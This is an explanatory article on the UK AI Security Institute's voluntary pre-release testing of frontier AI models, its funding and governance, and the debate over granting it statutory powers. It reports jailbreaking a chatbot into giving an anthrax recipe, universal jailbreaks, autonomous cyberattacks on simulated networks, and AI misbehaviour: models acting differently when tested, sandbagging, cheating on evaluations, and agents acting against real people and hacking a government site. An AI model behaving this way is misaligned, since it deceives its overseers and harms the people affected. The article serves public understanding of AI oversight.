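# The UK AI Security Institute and state testing of AI without statutory powers

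## What the AI Security Institute is and what it has no power to do

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the UK government. Its staff test the most capable AI systems, often before their developers release them to the public, and report their findings to ministers, allied governments and the developers. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Labour government that followed renamed it in February 2025. It is one of the largest and best-funded public bodies of its kind in the world, but it has no legal power to make companies do anything.

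A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developers are the companies that train these models, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Before releasing a model, a developer usually adds safeguards, which are measures to stop it from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. Safeguards can fail when people try repeatedly to get around them. A New York Times article from the spring of 2026, which The Indian Express carried, described four AISI experts asking a chatbot how to make weapons-grade anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe.

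Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside tester to use a model before its public release. Only the developer has the model at that stage, so only the developer can grant access. AISI cannot demand access or stop a release, because it has no statutory powers, which are powers given by an Act of Parliament. After release, AISI can use the model much as any customer can, and if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), AISI can run it on its own machines.

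### From taskforce to institute

Sunak traces the institute to a meeting at 10 Downing Street in 2023 with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," he told the New York Times. That April his government announced an AI taskforce with an initial £100m. *Nate Burnikell*, the official biography of a civil servant who led the taskforce's safety work, uses the name Foundation Model Taskforce, but by the autumn ministers were calling it the Frontier AI Taskforce.

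In November 2023 Sunak hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into a permanent institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the institute, laid its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), before Parliament. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Its three jobs were to evaluate advanced systems, do basic research on safety, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public.

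The testing depended on cooperation from the start. According to DSIT, the participants at Bletchley agreed that AI developers and deployers share responsibility for its safety, and that governments would pass test results to other countries where a model would be used, when they could do so safely. Leading AI companies had already pledged to give the taskforce "priority access" to their systems, but DSIT wrote only that it would "seek" the same for the new institute. The AI Security Institute did get some access, as it reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before deployment.

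Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, as ADS Advance reported that day in *UK AI Security Institute established*. He confirmed it to the House of Commons in a written statement on 24 February. An entry in the OECD's database of national AI policies, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), mistakenly dates the change to January 2025.

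In that statement Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on", risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said the team's work did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. This does not fit very well with the founding paper of 2023, in which the department listed societal impacts among four priorities for early testing and named biased outputs and systemic discrimination under that heading. So the remit narrowed on paper when the name changed, whatever the staff had been doing day to day. Kyle also added a team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office, and said that AISI would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

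### The legal position

AISI is a team within a government department. No Act of Parliament creates it or sets out what it may do. It therefore cannot force developers to hand over or change their models, and it cannot block or delay a release or fine anybody. A developer can legally refuse to hand over a model, or hand one over and change nothing after reading the results.

DSIT wrote in the founding paper that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for decisions about release. Its evaluations would not be pass/fail tests, set conditions for deployment, or aim to designate any system as "safe". There is a scientific reason as well as a legal one for not designating systems as safe. The department warned that an evaluation may miss the limits of what a model can do and may be unable to show that safeguards work. Even if AISI had legal powers, a clean result would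 mean only that its testers did not find a particular danger with the time and methods they had.

Companies were not obliged to take part, and the department relied on information and cooperation instead of statutory powers. It expected evaluations to serve as an early warning and to improve decisions by governments and companies. It said it was developing processes for companies to respond to the institute's findings, "taking action where governments identify potential risks".

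AISI therefore depends on developers' willingness to share information. On its website, the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches", but the New York Times reported that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained and created. These accounts could both be true if they refer to different companies or different kinds of detail, but AISI has no right to the information in either case.

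AISI still had no statutory powers in early December 2026, though there was pressure to change that. In November the House of Commons committee that covers business and science published a report on AI safety. According to the Society for Computers and Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the MPs found that AISI's work still depends on voluntary cooperation. They listed the lack of statutory powers to access models and of powers to halt unsafe development and deployment among ten critical weaknesses in the country's safeguards. A few weeks earlier the government had tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their products, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. But on 1 December ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human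 control, Burnham warns* still described the bill as "upcoming". Meanwhile Andy Burnham, prime minister since the summer, was relying on requests. He "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a 10 Downing Street release from the start of December.

Because no Act of Parliament established the institute, a future minister could also shrink, merge or close it without asking Parliament to repeal anything. Kyle renamed it by announcement, and Burnham moved it to another department in the same way. Its founders promised it annual funding for the rest of the decade, but only while it could show that it still needed the money.

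### Money, computing and staff

The AI Security Institute's website, as of 22 November 2026, puts its funding at £66m per financial year. The New York Times gave a figure of £360m of government money without saying what period it covered. The two figures almost certainly overlap. The larger one looks like a total, past or planned, that includes the annual budget, so adding them would count the same money twice. This is an inference from arithmetic. At £66m a year, £360m would last about five and a half years; alternatively, the taskforce's original £100m plus four years at £66m comes to £364m. The first £100m may not all have gone on safety, because some of the taskforce's duties, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed in the department in 2023.

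The £120m that the government announced on 24 October 2026 is unlikely to be part of the newspaper's £360m, which came months earlier. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* called the £120m "extra", and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* called it "additional", as did Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) after the chancellor, John Healey, had included it in his Budget. None of the three gives the period over which it will be spent. If it were all spent in a single year, the budget would rise from £66m to £186m, but spread over four years it would add £30m a year, an increase of a little under half.

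AISI also advertises priority access to more than £1.5bn of public computing through the national AI Research Resource and the government's supercomputing programme. That figure is the value of the machines and is not part of AISI's budget.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was due to receive about $10m in 2026, according to the New York Times. The newspaper compared this with AISI's £360m, or about $480m, but that sum covers several years. At the same exchange rate, AISI's annual £66m is about $88m, roughly nine times CAISI's funding for 2026.

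The technical team had more than 30 researchers by May 2024 and more than 100 in November 2026, by the institute's own count. The New York Times had earlier reported roughly 100 employees in total; the institute may have grown over the summer, or the two may have counted differently. Staff come from AI companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. Those below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is generous for the civil service but far less than the developers pay. Many of the staff turned down pay packages worth millions.

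### Which department it belongs to, and who runs it

Until July 2026 AISI belonged to DSIT. Burnham then abolished that department and divided its work among others. The government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, assigned responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. Two days later a government press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, named the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet as the destination. A minister, Ruth Anderson, gave Parliament the same answer, Computer Weekly reported.

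The second answer looks like a more precise version of the first, because the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet is a new body that brings together Downing Street and the core functions of the Cabinet Office. On 18 November 2026 the GOV.UK entry for the AI Security Institute read "AISI is part of the Cabinet Office", and that is the best short answer as of early December. Four days later the institute's own website still placed it in DSIT, although the same page already listed the directors appointed in August. The website is out of date on this point, and perhaps on others.

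Responsibility for AI can also be confusing because Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, works across both the Cabinet Office and the new business and science department. The Business and Trade Committee noted this in its *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to recent changes* (2026) and asked ministers to spell out who was responsible for what. The new prime minister's AI Taskforce, under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, is easy to confuse with the taskforce of 2023. It did not develop from that taskforce and exists mainly to spread the use of AI.

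AISI has had three directors. Oliver Ilott, a civil servant from the prime minister's private office, was a founding director and left for a senior post in DSIT in August 2025, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Adam Beaumont, who had been chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director that autumn. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* took the appointment as a sign that the focus on national security would last, and Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, went further and called it a step away from safety. Beaumont has since returned to GCHQ. Henry de Zoete has succeeded him, as UKTN reported on 21 August in *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete, a technology entrepreneur,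 led the work of setting up both the institute and the Bletchley summit as Sunak's adviser on AI, according to the official biography *Henry De Zoete*.

The chair, Ian Hogarth, ranks above the director. He is a technology investor who has held the post since the institute was a taskforce. He invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The vice-chair, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team, and one of the two research directors, Pawan Mudigonda, came from Google DeepMind.

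### What people disagree about

Few critics dispute AISI's expertise, but there is disagreement over what it achieves. According to the New York Times, its testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have examined. They pass these findings to the developers to fix, but it is harder to establish whether the public is safer as a result. AISI also depends on developers' goodwill, which Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, was referring to when she described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. Defenders think developers give AISI access because it cannot punish them. Critics reply that a developer can withdraw that access as soon as it has something to hide. There is also disagreement over whether other countries can do the same. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore are among those with similar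 institutes, and in December 2026 Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other governments. But very few of them could match its money, its staff or its access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which no other government body outside the United States was allowed to test in April.

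## How a voluntary test works, from the access agreement to the published result

A test usually begins when a developer agrees to take part and decides what to give AISI. AISI runs its tests and reports the results privately to the developer, who may fix something and let AISI test again. AISI or the developer may then publish some of the results.

### The agreement

The UK government has published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each covers AI policy broadly, including the use of AI in public services, and has only a few lines on AISI. The parties describe all three memoranda as voluntary and not legally binding.

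Kyle and Dario Amodei signed the first, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), on 13 February 2025. They agreed that Anthropic and AISI would continue their joint research on the capabilities and security risks of AI, but made no promise about access to models. That July, OpenAI committed to even less. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI.

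Only Google DeepMind made a commitment on access. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025), the company agreed to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum does not state that this access would come before release. The arrangement lasts 36 months and gives Google no advantage or disadvantage when competing for government business.

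The testing began before the memoranda were signed. Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind had worked with AISI since November 2023 to test its most capable models. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, months before either company signed any public document with DSIT. So AISI does not need a memorandum to run a test, and the practical terms are probably in other documents. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) refers to "respective agreements" with the two institutes, and all three memoranda allow for additional binding agreements, which could cover matters such as confidentiality.

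### What the developer lets the testers see

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by how much of a model's inner workings the tester can see.

| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Use the public product | How the product behaves, though refusals may hide what the model can do, and the finding comes too late for the launch |
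| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | A dangerous answer shows that the danger exists. Safe answers show much less, because nobody can try every request |
| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probability of each word, or train the model further on the tester's own data | A more precise estimate of how often the model succeeds, and a better idea of its upper limit |
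| White-box | See and change all the internals | The most accurate assessment available, with the best chance of finding hidden abilities |

Researchers have argued for years about how far down this table an outside tester needs to go. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for deeper access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit, because outputs are direct evidence of how a system behaves in practice. These positions are compatible, because a black-box test that finds something dangerous needs no further support, and deeper access matters most when the test finds nothing.

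Tests can be run with the model's safeguards on or off. To turn them off, a developer can supply a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and can disable the filters around the model. Charnock and colleagues still class this as black-box access, since the tester sees only outputs. When an ordinary model declines to answer a question about a pathogen, the tester may not be able to tell whether it lacked the knowledge or withheld it. Testing with the safeguards off shows what the model can do, while testing with them on shows what a member of the public could get out of it.

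AISI's access in 2025 was mostly black-box. For its work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave it helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users' conversations, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). Anthropic supplied versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, with documents on how its safeguards worked and live scores from its filters. The live scores count as grey-box access in the scheme above. Neither company reported giving AISI the model's weights or permission to retrain it. This was still more access than most outsiders get, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) cites the British and American government tests as examples of deeper access. AISI can get white-box access to open-weight models, such as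 the DeepSeek and GLM models it tested in 2026, without asking the developer.

The developer also chooses which version to hand over. Testing an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during development) leaves time to fix problems before launch, but the results may not hold for the released model. Testing the final version avoids this problem, but the results arrive when the developer is least willing to delay the launch.

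Developers have reasons to limit testers' access other than hiding flaws. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the defence think tank RUSI, lists model theft, leaks of intellectual property and attacks by state-sponsored hackers among the risks of giving outsiders access. The paper, which Google supported, covers private evaluators but not government regulators, so its findings apply only partly to AISI. But the basic worry is sound. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and design. They think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers or having testers work on site.

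### Capability evaluations and safeguard red-teaming

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, for example in hacking or biology. The testers want to see the model at its best, so they prefer a version without safeguards, give it suitable tools and let it make several attempts. Success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure is harder to interpret because the model might have succeeded with better tools or more time. A capability score is therefore safest to read as a minimum.

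In safeguard red-teaming, AISI's staff attack a model's safeguards to find their weaknesses. They look mainly for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get past the safeguards across a range of harmful requests. AISI's testers have found major gaps in every leading model they have examined, so readers learn very little from the fact that they broke a model's safeguards. It is more useful to know how long the testers took, how much skill they needed, and whether the developer would have noticed them.

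Any estimate of risk has to combine the two kinds of result. A model with little knowledge of biology poses little biological threat even if its safeguards are weak, and a very capable model may be safe to release if its safeguards hold. AISI also examines how models behave when nobody has asked them for anything harmful, including whether they would sabotage AI safety research.

### Reports, fixes and retests

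OpenAI has given the fullest public account of what happens between the test and the published result. AISI began red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI, the two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. OpenAI also built special configurations of its systems so that AISI could follow up on its earlier results. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters.

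AISI's testers had advantages that criminals would not have. They could read the monitors' reasoning, they knew how OpenAI had designed the safeguards, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Some of the flaws they found would therefore have been much harder for an outsider to find. Towards the end of the testing, universal jailbreaks against the whole system required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many warnings. OpenAI reported that AISI thought a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

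The work with Anthropic followed a similar pattern. Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several early versions of the filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the testers reported weaknesses before and after release. In critical periods the teams were in touch every day. Both companies concluded that testers find more through a continuing relationship than through a single test before launch. That seems right, although the companies had just described their cooperation as a success and were unlikely to conclude otherwise.

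### What reaches the public

AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes this work in a few paragraphs and refers readers to the two companies' websites for the details. The public therefore learned about the flaws from the companies whose products had them. AISI has a good reason to be discreet, since a detailed description of a working jailbreak would help attackers, but its discretion means outsiders can't check whether the companies left anything out.

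AISI publishes more about capabilities, though still selectively. Hurel and colleagues report that it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. In those years the headlines and summaries on AISI's blog named only five tested models, o1 and four versions of Claude. AISI pooled other results in publications such as the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of evaluations, and some appeared in developers' own documents. AISI named models more often in 2026, when it published separate posts on Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra.

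### The Mythos Preview evaluation

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of exercise. One is capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, and no model had completed any of these before April 2025.

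These challenges test one skill at a time, so AISI also built simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In one of them, "The Last Ones", the attacker must complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over entirely. AISI estimates this would take a human 20 hours. It told Mythos Preview to attack, gave it access to the network, and allowed it up to 100 million tokens per attempt. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes.) The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. No earlier model had finished, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

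Anthropic later gave AISI a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a second range that the first version could not complete, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

It is tempting to read these figures as success rates of 30% and 60% and conclude that the model had become twice as good. Ten attempts are too few for that. AISI gave the counts without confidence intervals, but they are easy to work out. Suppose that the model has some fixed probability $p$ of finishing on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. The probability of exactly $k$ successes in ten is then

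$$\binom{10}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{10-k}.$$

For a result of 3 in 10, the lower end of the 95% interval is about 7%, the value of $p$ at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is about 65%, the value at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The same calculation for 6 in 10 gives 26% to 88%.

The two intervals overlap between 26% and 65%, so both versions could have had the same true success rate. But two rates can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap a little, so a better check is Fisher's exact test, which compares the two counts directly. If the versions were equally good and finished nine of their twenty combined attempts, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. AISI would need around 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 30% from a true rate of 60% at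 the usual 5% threshold. That could use more than four billion tokens per version on this one exercise.

The newer checkpoint was probably better, since it also finished Cooling Tower, but the results from The Last Ones alone are weak evidence of that. For the same reason, identical scores of 3 in 10 do not show that GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview were equally capable.

In ten attempts, one genuine success is enough to show that a model can carry out the whole attack, and three successes make it unlikely that its true success rate is below about 7%. Such evidence may matter more than the exact rate to a government that wants early warning of a new danger, since an attacker can also try ten times. Failures are much less informative, because a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 31%.

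The intervals cover only chance variation between repeated attempts at one exercise, so they cannot be used to predict how the model would do on a different network. AISI's ranges had no active defenders, lacked security tools that real networks often have, and did not penalise the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business systems once it had been given network access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It also cautioned that the first version's failure on Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, revealed little about the model's ability to attack the equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computing part.

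### What a short test can miss

AISI often has very little time to test a model. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In three weeks or less, testers can run the tests they already have and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. More time would only partly help, because developers keep changing their models, and the version tested a month before launch may differ noticeably from the one released.

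The result also depends on how much work the testers let a model do on each task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by AISI researchers and academics, examines how scores change when that allowance grows. The main experiment used Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and gave models between ten and a thousand times the usual number of tokens. Scores kept rising well past the usual token limits in cybersecurity, on advanced mathematics problems and on some other tests, but rose less elsewhere. Newer models tended to reach higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may increasingly understate what the latest models can do. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more.

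A low token limit can still be useful. To compare models over time, AISI estimates the length of cyber task, measured in human working time, that each can complete with 80% reliability. It deliberately allows only 2.5 million tokens per task for this, and acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the figure. Even with it, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks, which AISI estimates would take a human expert at least eight hours each, so the test can no longer show how much better the model is than its predecessors or how it would do on longer tasks. The limit also affects how to interpret any AISI result, because a high limit shows what a well-funded attacker might achieve, while a low one is a better guide to what an amateur could do.

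Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rate of deception might have reflected an awareness of being tested. A model could also hide its abilities by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 AISI published a study of ten ways to detect it. Disguising a test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which an AI agent in a supposedly sealed environment identified the institute and one of its human operators.

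Cheating can inflate scores, since a model that finds a shortcut may appear to have a skill it lacks. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Its April post on Mythos Preview did not discuss the possibility of cheating, so readers cannot tell whether AISI had checked the three successful attempts for shortcuts. Simulations also do not always keep agents away from real systems. In one of AISI's cyber tests, agents took action against real people and organisations.

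Even a careful test covers a model in only one configuration at one time. A developer can later add tools, change the filters or replace the model with a newer version under the same name. Some of the weaknesses AISI found at OpenAI were in how the company had assembled the product, and a test of the model alone would have missed them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing a model through an external connection also does not show how its developer uses it internally. AISI has begun to examine part of this internal use by stress-testing the systems companies use to monitor their own AI agents.

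The second Mythos Preview checkpoint was a change of this kind. After the stronger results, AISI warned that later versions of the same model can alter the institute's estimate of what the most advanced AI can do.

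## The case for building expertise first and legislating later

AI models change quickly, which makes them hard to test, and ministers have argued since 2023 that it also makes them hard to write laws about. The Conservative government chose to build expertise inside government first and consider binding rules once it knew more. Labour has kept this approach, although its ministers have been vaguer about when they would start legislating.

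Sunak (2023) first made this argument in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, a week before the Bletchley summit. He said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the companies developing it, that they had reasons to hurry, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He announced the institute rather than proposing a law, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

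### Why ministers did not start with a law

In 2023 the government knew much less about frontier models than the companies did. DSIT's founding paper for the Institute pointed out that nobody outside the companies could verify the results of their safety tests. Existing regulators were not much better informed. At a Communications and Digital Committee hearing that November (*Large language models*, 2023), the Bishop of Leeds said regulators had recently told the committee that they had the capacity to deal with whatever was coming, but also that they had no idea what was coming. Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, replied that the government had no philosophical objection to legislation, but he wanted to base it on evidence, which he thought did not yet exist for frontier AI anywhere in the world.

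Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called Sunak's version of this argument "overly bleak" in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), saying it ignored a great deal of research on how AI works and how to reduce its social and ethical risks. He and the ministers may have had different risks in mind. By 2023, researchers had studied biased hiring software for years, but they could not predict whether the next frontier model would help someone make a pathogen. Lack of knowledge is therefore a much stronger reason to delay legislation on pathogen risks than on hiring software.

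Ministers also worried that measures introduced too soon, even highly targeted ones, could miss the real risks, go out of date and stifle innovation, according to Mayer Brown's *A principles-based approach* (2024), which summarises the government's February 2024 position. A few months earlier, Ian Hogarth, now AISI's chair, had described the pace of AI development to the Communications and Digital Committee. He said developers had increased the computing power that goes into a single model about 100 million times in a decade, and might increase it up to a million times more in the next.

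But if AI keeps changing at the same speed, a law written in 2028 will become outdated as quickly as one written in 2023. Waiting helps only if officials learn things that stay true from one generation of models to the next, such as what access a tester needs or how much a test result depends on the computing budget, and AISI has learned some of this.

Ministers knew that existing law left a gap for frontier models, and they chose to study it before filling it. The government's general policy is to regulate AI where people use it, through the regulators for each sector, and Narayan still defended that policy in a December 2025 debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025). But in its February 2024 response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government accepted that general-purpose systems did not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, and that a business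 using such a system may be badly placed to find or fix its flaws. If a hospital's software and a recruiter's both run on the same model, a single fault can do damage in both places, and neither the health regulator nor the equality regulator can easily reach the company that trained it.

They also needed people who could do the research. A research body can offer scientists early access to unreleased models and the chance to publish, while a regulator offers more casework and enforcement. Scientists may plausibly prefer the research body, but there is little direct evidence for this. In February 2026 Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026) that he was sure the institute's change of name had affected its ability to attract particular kinds of talent, but the change was before his time and he gave no figures. At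 the same hearing he said that Ofcom, the communications regulator, was hiring many more machine-learning engineers than before. Regulators can evidently recruit some technical staff, though they might struggle to attract the people who leave OpenAI or Google DeepMind for AISI.

Ministers also had a national security reason to keep the testing within government. To judge whether a model's advice on nerve agents or malware is dangerous, a tester may need to know state secrets. Sunak concluded that only governments could properly assess these risks, and DSIT used the same reasoning in the founding paper. This is a strong argument for a government tester, but not for denying it legal powers, since officials with security clearance could do the same work under a statute.

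Finally, a voluntary scheme could start immediately. Lizzie Greenhalgh, the official then in charge of AI regulation, told the Lords committee that the institute could "crack on" under voluntary agreements, but legislation would take time. Camrose described the scheme as a way to "test and iterate", so that ministers would eventually write better rules and the industry would accept them more readily. He suspected that binding requirements would "inevitably" come at some point.

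### Partners and enforcers

Supporters of the arrangement also believe that companies show more to a partner than to an enforcer. Oliver Ilott, then AISI's director, told a standards summit in March 2025 that developers submitted their models because they wanted to hear about dangers in their software (Hersey, 2025, *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). A company that gives AISI a model gets free advice from some of the best testers in the world without risking a fine. If those testers could punish the company for what they found, its lawyers would have good reason to limit disclosure to what the law required.

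In 2025, OpenAI gave AISI's testers more than access to its models, and a company might withhold that kind of extra help. Parliament could make a company hand over a model, but would find it much harder to make the company's engineers helpful. The founding paper gives another reason for working as partners. Competition law and trade secrecy limit what rival developers can tell each other, and DSIT hoped the institute could act as a trusted intermediary, passing on warnings that the companies could not easily exchange directly.

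The argument is strongest where the company and the state want the same thing. Both want to close a hole in a filter, especially one that takes a week to fix. Their interests may differ if a test suggests that a model is too dangerous to launch, because the company could lose months of sales by cooperating. A company that expects this result has a reason to give the testers less time or an older version, and without statutory powers the institute can only ask for more time or a newer version.

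When the Bishop of Leeds asked what would happen if a company declined to follow the government's safety suggestions, Camrose answered that if it had broken no existing rule, its refusal would be evidence for regulating, and for doing so quickly. Companies may therefore have cooperated partly to avoid legislation. That would make the voluntary system more durable than one based on goodwill alone, but only while companies believe the government would legislate. If AISI's evidence is meant to lead to binding rules, companies also have a reason to withhold help, because helping AISI find serious dangers strengthens the case for regulating them.

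Narayan cited the British record as proof that partnership works. In July 2026 he told the Business and Trade Committee's inquiry *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) that only the UK and the United States had pre-deployment access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He credited "state capacity" rather than regulation. Expertise probably did help, since companies have little reason to show models to testers who cannot tell them anything useful. But Britain also started early, is a close American ally, and kept open the possibility of a law. One country's experience cannot show how much each factor mattered, or whether a legal duty would have damaged relations with the companies.

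### What has to go right

Building expertise before legislating only works if Parliament passes a law before serious harm occurs. In September 2023 Jean Innes, who was about to take over the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, told the Lords committee that Britain had twelve years to think about in vitro fertilisation, but that with AI "we do not have 12 years". The first baby conceived by IVF was born in 1978, and Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, after a long inquiry.

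Three years later, after an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website and accessed private data, Narayan said a breach of Britain's own cyber defences seemed "likely, if not inevitable", according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. Such a breach would make it hard to keep describing this as a period of study before the danger begins, though it would not by itself prove that waiting to legislate was a mistake, because a British law might not have prevented it.

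The strategy also works only if companies keep giving access at least until Parliament has acted. If they withdraw it early, the government will have neither current evidence nor the power to get it. Narayan himself called Britain's ability to get models "very tenuous" in July. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that in October, after a dispute over access that involved the White House, he said a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He used the fragility of access as a reason not to disturb the arrangement, but it is an equally good reason to secure access by law while relations are friendly, if a British law could bind American companies in practice.

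The state also has to legislate when the evidence calls for it. In 2024, ministers expected that countries would want binding measures if AI kept advancing and voluntary measures proved too weak for the risk. But they set no date, and they would act only when "confident that it's the right thing to do", a phrase quoted in Mayer Brown's *UK Government Response to AI Regulation Consultation* (2024). A&O Shearman's *What is in store for UK AI* cites press reports from January 2024 that the government would publish a series of tests for deciding when to legislate. Such tests would have made the promise of legislation much firmer, because if nobody says in advance what evidence would be enough, the government can treat any new finding as a reason for more study.

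Camrose thought binding rules would come eventually, and that trouble with the voluntary system would bring them sooner. Narayan, by contrast, told the Business and Trade Committee that whether to legislate was "secondary" to the outcome, and asked why the government should switch from a mechanism that was delivering it. He did not rule out a statute, and in August 2026 he told Reuters that the government would look at regulation if the right mechanism changed over time. But if good access counts as a reason not to legislate, the institute's success postpones the law that its evidence was supposed to improve. The voluntary system, meant as a first stage, could then permanently replace legislation without anyone deciding that it should.

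By October the tone had changed again. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quoted Narayan as saying in a speech on the 12th, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

### When waiting pays

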